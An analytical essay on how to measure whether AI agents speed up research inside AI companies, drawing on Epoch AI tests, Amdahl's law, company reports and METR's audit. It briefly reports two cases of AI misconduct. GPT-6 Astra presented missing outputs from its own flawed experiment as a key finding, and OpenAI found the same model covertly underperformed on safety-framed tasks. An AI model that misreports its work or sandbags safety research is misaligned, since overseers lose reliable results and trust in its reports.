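Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own jobs. The original idea was to choose tasks its staff do regularly, test how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

Epoch AI then expanded the test to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the work by hand against a list of what they would expect from a colleague.

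In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The score also does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones.

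In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. The report could still meet most of its requirements, such as running the experiment and presenting the data clearly, but this one mistake invalidates its main conclusion.

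Epoch AI published another round on 17 November, again with six models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so a buyer relying on that index would not have expected such a large difference in practical work.

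| Published | Model | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

If the tasks and grading stayed the same between rounds, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in less than six weeks and OpenAI's didn't improve. With so few tasks, though, a good or bad result on one or two could move an average by several points.

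In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. This gives some reason to worry about Anthropic's use of Claude to grade Claude. However, in the November results, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Work of that quality can save money, even if it falls short of what Epoch AI wants from its own staff.

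The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before the October round, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models will keep failing the remaining ones, however much of the staff's work they take over. The share of staff time spent on the remaining tasks would better measure how far automation has gone.

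The employee standard is also an expectation, not a measured human result. An experienced employee might miss some requirements too on a first attempt, without questions or comments from colleagues. In METR's study of agent pull requests, maintainers rejected some human code that their projects had already merged. Epoch AI could test its standard in a similar way by grading a few employees' first drafts without telling the graders who wrote them.

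The Remote Labor Index, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges then compare the results with what a paid professional produced. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's launch. Agents get no credit for meeting most but not all of a client's requirements, so this score can't be compared with Epoch AI's averages. Few of the projects resemble AI research.

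Epoch AI's work is closer to an AI company's, but the mix of tasks is different because its staff study AI and don't build the large models themselves. A research engineer at OpenAI probably spends more of the week on coding and other clearly defined tasks, which Hong and colleagues found the models did best. The failures in planning experiments and interpreting results are more relevant, because people at OpenAI have to do those things too. But a researcher there would normally send an agent's first attempt back with comments, and neither of Epoch AI's rounds shows how much better the second attempt would have been.

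Outside studies also lag behind the models that companies use. New models came out while Epoch AI was still writing up InnovationEval, and METR published its follow-up trial six months after starting it. Company staff can also have a model before the public does, so even an outside test published on release day can be weeks or months behind what they are using.

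## Whether faster staff mean faster AI progress

Even a perfect measurement of staff uplift wouldn't show how quickly a company's models improve. AI research also needs computing power, and some steps may take as long as they did before agents existed. Individual researchers can therefore become several times faster while overall AI progress speeds up much less. Some of the companies' safety thresholds concern this overall speedup, known as end-to-end acceleration.

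### How slow steps limit the gain

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Staff spend six of them writing code and fixing bugs, and the other four choosing experiments, reviewing code, discussing results and waiting for training runs. Agents then make the coding and debugging 4 times as fast, which cuts six weeks to one and a half. The project now takes 5.5 weeks, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did the coding and debugging instantly, the other four weeks would remain, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

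| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 4 times faster | That share 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 2.5 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 3.5 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

A company whose agents already code quickly may gain more by using them for new kinds of work than by making them code even faster. In the table, extending a fourfold speedup from 60% of the work to 80% helps more than raising the speedup on that 60% to tenfold.

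The four slow weeks make up 73% of the faster project, up from 40% of the original. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Slow steps can also get slower. If code review took one of the four weeks and the extra code doubles that to two, the project takes 6.5 weeks and the speedup falls from 1.8 times to 1.5. Anthropic describes its code review backlog as a sign of Amdahl's law. Its staff and their models now also produce far more proposals, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and choosing among them takes time.

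Amdahl's law describes how long a single job takes, though, and a researcher who is waiting for a training run can work on something else. Suppose two of the four slow weeks are spent waiting. Each project used to need eight weeks of her attention and now needs three and a half. By overlapping projects, she could finish about 2.3 times as many as before, even though each one still takes 5.5 weeks from start to finish, but she would need enough chips to run 2.3 times as many experiments.

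### Computing power as a second limit

Suppose a team has 1,000 chips, and each experiment uses 100 of them for a week. The team can run ten experiments a week. Before it had agents, its staff could prepare only eight. With agents they can prepare 32, but the chips can run only ten, so staff who work four times as fast produce 25% more experiments. They may also produce better ones, because they can pick the best ten of the 32.

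A simple formula shows how the two inputs might combine:

pace of progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

Labour here means how much work the staff can do with their AI tools. Labour and compute both start at 1. The exponents are illustrative and give the two inputs equal weight.

| Labour | Compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
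| 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Unchanged | 4 times | 2 times |

Quadrupling labour only doubles the pace of AI progress unless the company also buys more chips. Quadrupling compute also doubles the pace, so an outsider who saw progress double couldn't tell from that alone whether agents or chips were responsible.

The formula probably overstates the effect of extra labour, because it lets a company make up for any shortage of chips by adding enough staff or agents. The formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software production doesn't allow this. If labour and compute mattered equally, and were as hard to substitute for each other as they estimated for code and human effort, quadrupling labour would make progress only 1.25 times as fast, and unlimited labour only 1.26 times. How much extra labour speeds up progress is also unsettled, as Redwood Research finds exponents from 0.3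 to 0.7 plausible.

On the other hand, labour can sometimes get more out of the same compute. If an agent rewrites the code for an experiment so that it runs 20% faster, the same chips can run 20% more experiments. Anthropic's speed test showed that agents are already very good at this on small programs. Anthropic thinks the pace of fully automated AI research would depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI found efficiencies like these.

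OpenAI has published some indirect evidence that its researchers could use more chips than they have. On 7 August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

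Staff therefore found other work for most of the freed chips within a week, as we'd expect if experiments were already waiting for chips. But the new work wasn't necessarily important, and researchers may have used the chips for experiments they had earlier judged not worth running.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their overall pace

OpenAI doesn't expect its overall progress to rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments. To improve a model, its researchers have to devise a change, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful change to a main training run. OpenAI says a failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. It still says its data fit a widespread impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it doesn't estimate by how much.

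A follow-up in November gave more detail on how unevenly agents perform. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. Averages across tasks can hide the steps where a project is most likely to stall. If a project needed one training-run check and one of these coding tasks, and success at one didn't affect the other, an agent would complete both only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25).

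In the same follow-up, OpenAI lists three measures of output: lines of code changed, research experiments, and a capability index called OpenAI ECI. Only the index measures how good the resulting models are.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that AI already lets it move "much faster" than before it had effective AI tools. It argues that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents can do much of this. Anthropic expects that even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, people will concentrate on that single-digit percentage of the work while Claude does the rest.

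If choosing directions is 8% of the original work, Amdahl's law allows up to a 12.5-fold speedup. But a small share of the work can take a large share of the time if people have to wait for training runs before choosing again. Anthropic also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. That supports its point that agents can do much of the work, but it is equally a reason to expect compute to limit the gain.

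Choosing directions may also get harder for people who no longer do the rest of the research. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks, they don't understand why, and they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing. On such days, a researcher has to catch up on the details before she can make a good decision, which uses up some of the time that agents saved her.

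Anthropic's essay also describes hypothetical companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up could make up at most 1% of the original work for a hundredfold gain, and at most 0.1% for a thousandfold gain. A company that still needed an hour of human judgement for every 40 hours of the original work couldn't get past a 40-fold gain.

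Anthropic's best reply is that those steps may speed up. It suggests that models could eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. It also expects organisations to get better at finding and removing their bottlenecks. The evidence on taste is mixed so far. Claude has improved at picking the next step in an investigation, but in the test by Owen and Bye, agents working alone achieved at most 15% of the gain from a published training method. People working with agents might well do better.

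None of this quantifies "much faster". In April, Anthropic judged that making staff four times as productive would make progress less than twice as fast. A company that progressed 50% faster could reasonably say it was moving much faster and still be below the doubling in Anthropic's safety threshold.

### Google DeepMind's assessment

Google DeepMind has given a more direct answer about the overall pace of AI research than either of its rivals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with its new flagship model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also finds that agents are automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

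Much of the evidence for the finding on acceleration comes from Google's General Capability Index, an internal measure of how capable its models are. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains how Epoch AI's public index, a similar measure, combines 39 benchmarks into one score. A single score can capture most of the difference between models because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. If AI research speeds up, a graph of these scores over time should bend upwards.

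Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google's index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more compute and more organisational investment rather than to AI doing the research.

Outside test results make that explanation plausible. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 53 on a separate index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came out more than seven months earlier and was Google's last model above its cheaper Flash class. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, so a cheaper model had made nearly half of the gain before Argon. The remaining 12 points could come largely from Google putting more resources into a bigger model. A company can jump above its trend in this way even if its researchers work no faster.

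If Google attributed every above-trend score to compute, it could never find an acceleration. It could avoid this by predicting, before it trains the next model, what score to expect from the larger compute budget. Anything above the prediction would then need another explanation. The phrase "organisational investment" is also broad enough to include money spent on making agents more useful to researchers.

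According to secondary accounts of the assessment, Google also drew on a suite of internal tasks and a survey of senior staff. A task suite can show which steps agents can do, but not whether the whole process has become faster. Senior staff see many projects at once, so they are better placed than most to notice a change in overall pace. But they can't observe what Google would have achieved this year without AI, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their speed even on their own tasks.

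### What the 88 percent means

The most widely reported number from Google's assessment is the share of code changes that still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, which was about 88% according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The secondary accounts also report that the share of pull requests made by autonomous agents rose from 7.5% to 11.9%.

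The 88% is almost certainly 100% minus the 11.9% of pull requests that were autonomous, so the two figures are one piece of evidence. The same change can be described accurately in two ways that leave very different impressions: the share of autonomous pull requests grew by 59%, or the share of changes needing human help fell from 92.5% to 88.1%.

The same article reports a much larger change in how much of the code AI writes. The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement, presumably meaning at least that much, rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. AI completed only about one in eight changes by itself. Even if all of those were among the 91%, people still had to guide or contribute to the rest, which made up about 79% of all changes.

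Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the growth in autonomous pull requests speeds up research. If these pull requests take no human time and would otherwise take as long as any others, the rise in their share from 7.5% to 11.9% would make coding about 5% faster (92.5 ÷ 88.1). If coding is 60% of research, the whole process would speed up by about 3%, which would be nearly impossible to see in Google's overall progress.

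This calculation leaves out the help people get with the other 88%, which could matter much more. Like OpenAI's count of interventions, the 88% doesn't show how much time people spend guiding the agents, so the uplift could be small or large.

### Whether an index could show a modest speedup

"No significant acceleration" can mean that AI has no effect on the pace of research, or that the effect is too small for the index to show. Google doesn't measure its models on Epoch AI's scale, but Epoch AI's data give a sense of how large an effect would have to be. The best scores on that index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a company's models normally improve at that rate and agents then speed up its research:

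| Speedup in overall progress | Extra points after 6 months | Extra points after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 7 |
| 100% | 7 | 14 |

Individual scores are uncertain by a few points. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. If research went 20% faster, the extra gain in a model's score after six months would be less than half the width of that interval, and even after a year it could be mistaken for the effect of one unusually good model. A doubling of the pace would be hard to miss within a year. If Google's index is about as precise, its steady trend is good evidence against a doubling but weak evidence against a 20% speedup. Redwood's formula gives a similar figure, 18%, for Redwood's guess about Anthropic in April.

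Indexes of this kind have shown large accelerations before. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results, some straight and some bending upwards, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's own index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task agents can complete began rising 40% faster in October 2024.

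Agents can't have been the main cause of the acceleration. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and agents at the time could do very little research by themselves. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and to the companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore speed up progress sharply with little help from agents, and a future acceleration wouldn't by itself show that AI was improving AI.

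Growth in compute and staff makes the inference harder still. When both grow while progress speeds up, they may explain the whole change, as Google argues in the case of Argon. But they can also hide a real contribution from agents when the rate of progress stays steady. AI companies have been adding chips and people for years, so the normal rate already includes that growth. If the easiest improvements are also running out, a company has to put in more effort every year just to maintain the same rate.

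Suppose that Google's score rose by 14 points last year. This year good ideas are harder to find, so without agents even a larger budget would have raised the score by only 12 points. Agents add another 2, which brings the total back to 14. Agents have then made progress about 17% faster than it would otherwise have been, but the graph is a straight line, just as it would be if agents had added nothing and the budget alone had raised the score by 14 points.

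Google's finding is therefore stronger evidence of the trend than of how much agents contribute to it, because it is based on comparing this year with last year, not with the same year without agents. Google could measure how much its methods have improved by training a model of the same size each quarter, with the same amount of compute and the best methods then available. It would still need to work out how much of that improvement came from its agents and how much from extra staff and experiments.

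### Kavukcuoglu's statement

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This seems to contradict the assessment the company published the month before.

Part of the difference comes from what the term means. The News International describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next AI systems. That is a much weaker condition than AI doing that work without people, and Google's finding that agents have automated some components of research comes close to meeting it. Kavukcuoglu also said Google would maintain human oversight.

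Both statements could also be true of the same speedup. If agents made Google's progress 20% faster, they would account for about a sixth of its gains (0.2 ÷ 1.2). An executive might well call that a major factor, but it would hardly show on a capability index over a few months. Google's agents may also have become more useful since the company gathered its evidence for the October report, though a few weeks is a short time for the overall pace to change much.

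The article connects self-improvement with Google's faster launch schedule, which included four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Launches are poor evidence of faster research, because a company can base several models on the same earlier discoveries, release them within weeks, and choose the dates for commercial reasons. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, so compute is an obvious alternative explanation.

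Google has reasons both to overstate and to understate the acceleration. A chief executive promoting new models benefits if people believe the lab's AI is speeding up its own development, while a safety report that found a large acceleration could trigger stricter precautions. The October assessment deserves more weight because it uses a stated measure, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure. An acceleration of 10% or 20% would fit both statements, and Google's index probably couldn't distinguish it from none.

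## How far the reports can be checked and compared

Nobody outside Google can tell which of its two accounts is closer to the truth, because the records behind both are inside the company. Nearly every figure from OpenAI and Anthropic also rests on records that outsiders can't see. Anthropic argues in its June essay that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it takes direct evidence from within the companies. If so, the evidence has to come from organisations with a stake in the result.

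### Reasons to exaggerate

Anthropic published that essay about a week after filing confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's valuation at $965 billion and reported that some observers wondered whether the essay was also meant to stir up hype. Anthropic had promised data of this kind in May, so the publication date alone isn't strong evidence of that motive. But Anthropic presumably knew its listing plans by May, and Axios called even the promise partly "a positioning play".

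OpenAI's figures also help to sell its products. OpenAI repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay for business readers, where it also explains that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value. Some of the exaggeration comes from journalists. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the 3.1 as days of research output, though it measures only how long the agents run. Kahn also wrote that several teams had ended their office hours, but OpenAI reported only one.

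Toner and colleagues give three reasons the companies' disclosures are patchy. Companies often have little incentive to spend much on collecting the data, some of the data would help competitors, and companies can share data selectively to support a story that attracts investors.

Selective sharing can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose a company tracks twelve independent measures, none of which has really changed, and each is as likely to drift up as down in a given quarter. There is a 93% chance that at least four will rise, giving the company four encouraging charts to publish. Chance can't explain a headline figure as large as an eightfold rise in code, though. The bigger worry is that readers can't tell why a measure is missing. If a company doesn't publish how many improvements reached its main training runs, the number could be secret, hard to count or disappointing.

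Dropping a measure causes a similar problem. OpenAI had good reasons to stop using two internal tests in July 2026, but readers lost two ways to compare later models with earlier ones. A company could avoid this by running the old test and its replacement on the same model for one release.

### Admissions and calls for regulation

The companies also publish results unfavourable to their agents. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure an overstatement, and The Decoder quotes the company as saying that Claude's code was "somewhat worse" than human code in late 2025. Anthropic reported that its models rarely improved on a researcher's strong decisions, and OpenAI reported how often people had to step in on longer tasks. Google reported no significant acceleration.

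These admissions are better evidence of honesty than the companies' warnings about danger. When a company warns that AI may soon build its own successors, it also advertises how powerful the technology is, but admitting that a headline number is too high has little promotional value.

Calls for regulation are harder to judge. On the day OpenAI released its research figures, it published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Kahn, Pachocki wanted the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. A company that had invented its numbers would risk exposure by inviting auditors. But supporting a law has little effect on a company until the law passes, and rules can benefit a large company if smaller rivals find them harder to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump,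 has accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda" of this kind, which Anthropic denies.

Anthropic also risks little by supporting a pause in AI development, because its support applies only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stop under the same conditions. Nolan thinks such an agreement is unlikely.

### Reasons to understate

A high figure can also create problems for the company that reports it. The companies' safety frameworks can require stronger security, or even a halt to development, when there is evidence of a large acceleration. Reporting it may draw regulators' attention and help competitors see which methods work.

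Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included a fourfold staff estimate, which would appeal to customers, and an estimate that overall progress had less than doubled, which kept the company below its own threshold. As METR points out, Anthropic hasn't published the method behind the second estimate, so outsiders can't check the step on which the safety conclusion depends.

Companies don't always choose the answer that avoids extra precautions. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, which triggered stricter security requirements. A Critical rating would have been much more disruptive, so this case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a result could stop its work.

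Stricter rules also make it more tempting for a company to report a low number. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This leaves the public with less protection, but it gives Anthropic less reason to report a low number.

### What outsiders have checked

The closest outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

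METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and partly about safety, because a detailed account of how agents speed up research would help anyone trying to do the same. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about the removed evidence instead of following its reasoning. They are still better off than if they had only the company's own account, since METR doesn't sell Claude and has told them how much is missing.

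Even with access to the redacted evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to put it together, since much of it had several plausible interpretations. Disagreements about acceleration would therefore probably continue even after full disclosure. Toner and colleagues expected this, because people who disagree about automated research also hold different assumptions about how research works and can interpret the same data differently.

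Outsiders can also do calculations with the figures that companies publish. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become from the eightfold rise in code. The note gives Kwa's own view, and some colleagues disagree with it. In its simplest version, agents speed up only coding:

uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, the uplift is 2.8 times. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5 times, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

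The weak point is β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa chose partly by asking people what seemed reasonable. The uplift is 1.9 times if that share was 30% and 4.3 times if it was 70%. If half of the new lines are padding, M falls to 4 and the middle estimate drops to 2 times. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents, along with a check of how wordy the agents' code is.

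Kwa also found that Anthropic's chart defines an "active contributor" as anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. A salesperson who makes one small change therefore lowers the average for a year. If more people outside engineering have started to merge code, the chart understates the rise in engineers' own output.

Other checks use public code. OpenAI publishes the Codex repository, and Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor's output came to more than 24 hours of such work, which is decent evidence of a real speedup for some people. However, the hours are only model estimates, and Codex is a product, so the result may not apply to research code.

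A second analysis from the same group, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured recent growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices. If the median researcher's $600 a day doubled every month for a year, it would reach about $2.5 million a day. Growth must slow long before that, and even a trend that fits the data well can't show how much research this use has produced.

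Having academic co-authors doesn't make a study independent. David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton helped write Johnston and colleagues' paper on Codex use, which discloses that both did so as paid contractors for OpenAI. Other researchers would need access to the same usage data to repeat the analysis.

### Which figures can be compared

The table shows how the main kinds of report are designed. "Partly" means a company has described its method but withheld something an outsider would need to repeat it, such as the code, the tasks or the grader's instructions.

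| Kind of report | Unit | Baseline | Grader | Sample | Public method? | Reported by another company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | Lines or characters | None | Attribution software | Code that staff merge or approve | Partly | Yes, with other definitions |
| Code per engineer | Lines merged per day | Anthropic's own past | None | Anyone who merged code in the past year | Partly | OpenAI reports lines changed |
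| Agent running time | Agent-workdays | Staff workdays | None | OpenAI's research organisation | Partly | No close match |
| Experiments | Experiments per active experimenter | OpenAI's own past | None | Staff who run experiments | Partly | No close match |
| Repeated pull requests | Share of attempts passed | Finished staff work | Hidden tests | Undisclosed number of tasks | Partly | No close match |
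| Faster training code | Speedup or time saved | A human result | Timer and quality checks | One small program | Partly | Yes, on another program |
| Weak-to-strong research | Share of gap recovered | Two researchers, seven days | Hidden answers | Nine agents | Mostly | No close match |
| Success in work sessions | Share of tasks | None | Model judge | Staff sessions with agents | Partly | Yes, with other rules |
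| Choosing the next step | Share of comparisons won | The researcher's choice | Model judge | 256 selected moments | Partly | No close match |
| Staff surveys | Multiple of output | An imagined week without AI | The employee | 16 to 132 staff | Mostly | Google surveyed senior staff |
| Capability index | Index score | The company's own trend | Benchmarks | The company's models | Partly | Yes, on another scale |

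Only four of the eleven compare an agent's work with a person's: repeated pull requests, faster training code, weak-to-strong research and choosing the next step. The weak-to-strong experiment is the only one for which a company described having its own researchers work on the problem for a set time, and the researchers and agents didn't work under equal conditions.

None of the figures can be used as they stand to rank the companies fairly. The training-code tests come closest, because time is measured the same way at every company and a reader can convert time saved into a speedup. But Anthropic and OpenAI start from different programs, so a 10-fold speedup on one may be easier than a 4-fold speedup on the other. The comparison would be good if they gave their agents the same program and budget. A shared capability index would also work across companies. Epoch AI already publishes one,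 but it compares the models rather than the research that produced them.

Code per engineer, agent running time, experiments and session success rates are more useful for tracking one company over time, but only while the company keeps its definitions and grader the same. When a definition has to change, the company can publish figures under both the old and new definitions for one period, as Google's engineers did when they calculated AI's share of code with and without pasted text.

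Anthropic's staff surveys are hard to compare with one another because the company changed the question, the scale and the type of average between them. Comparing companies by the share of code written by AI or by session success rate is no more reliable, because differing definitions can account for most of the difference.

### A common test in dollars

METR (2026) has proposed a common measure that every company could use, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the cost of computing for experiments, which comparisons based on working time leave out.

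To find an agent's expenditure horizon, METR plots how much people improve the result for each amount spent, does the same for the agent, and finds where the two lines cross. Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500. An agent reaches a 1% improvement for $1,000 and 1.2% by $3,000, then gets stuck. People would also have reached 1.2% for $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With $10,000, people would reach 4%, while the agent would still be at about 1.2%.

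METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Answers from two frequent contributors implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents six times, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR timed the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thinks only about 70% of the best models' contributions met the contest maintainer's standards for merging.

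The cost of human work is very uncertain. METR's agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The measure covers only agents working alone, so it misses what a researcher can do with an agent's help. A company could inflate its score by training a model on the contest beforehand, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does. Companies could make this less likely by using several hard problems and keeping some private.

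If agents become better value than people at every budget, the two lines never cross, so the measure stops working. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated research.

### What companies could report regularly

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published three measurements that it hopes will help the public follow development inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's numbers.

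Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor these measurements, verify safety practices and report incidents. This could be a large improvement on occasional company essays, since the evaluators could see falling figures as well as rising ones. The benefit would depend heavily on whether they could publish unwelcome figures without Anthropic's permission, as METR's experience with redactions suggests.

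*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies and third parties track a wider set of measures, including how researchers spend their time and the capital share of research spending, meaning the part that goes to things such as computing instead of people. If a laboratory spends $700 million on computing and $300 million on staff, its capital share is 70%. A rise to 90% might mean that agents were replacing researchers, or only that the company had bought chips for a larger training run, so the figure needs to be read alongside the other measures.

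OpenAI's November follow-up covers how its researchers spend their time and how agent use compares with the cost of human labour. If Anthropic reported its researchers' time in the same categories, Kwa would no longer have to guess the value of β.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also asks whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Scores can depend on how a task is framed. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

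Toner and colleagues identified measurements of research progress as valuable and fairly easy to collect now. One example is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If this falls from 1,000 chip-days to 400 in a year, the company's methods have become 2.5 times as efficient, regardless of how many lines of code its staff wrote. Some companies already measure this but may not want to publish it, because competitors could use it to work out how far ahead or behind they are.

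### Disclosure and the law

OpenAI's proposals go far beyond what current law requires. It wants public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement to be mandatory, and it later called for shared standards, including common rules for reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring companies to report how their internal agents compare with their research staff. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Those summaries aren't public, and the law doesn't require a company to report the share of its code written by AI, how much AI raises its staff's productivity, or its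 pace of progress. New York's RAISE Act, which borrows heavily from SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027.

In the European Union, companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Toner and colleagues found that both the code and SB 53 do little to make the automation of research visible. They also warn that the AI Act may not reach a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, where much of the work in these reports takes place.

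A strict reporting law could lead companies to tell government agencies less. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies were quite willing to share information with agencies informally, and a legal duty might give company lawyers more control over what staff can say. A list of required measures could also go out of date, as OpenAI's pull-request test did.

Under one option in the workshop report, companies would give detailed, sensitive data to the government and a more general account to the public. Officials could then read the sort of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment without competitors seeing it. The report also suggests protecting employees who speak up. Most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct, and a company that privately measures a large acceleration but publishes a small one may not have broken any law. SB 53 includes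 some protections specifically for AI company staff.
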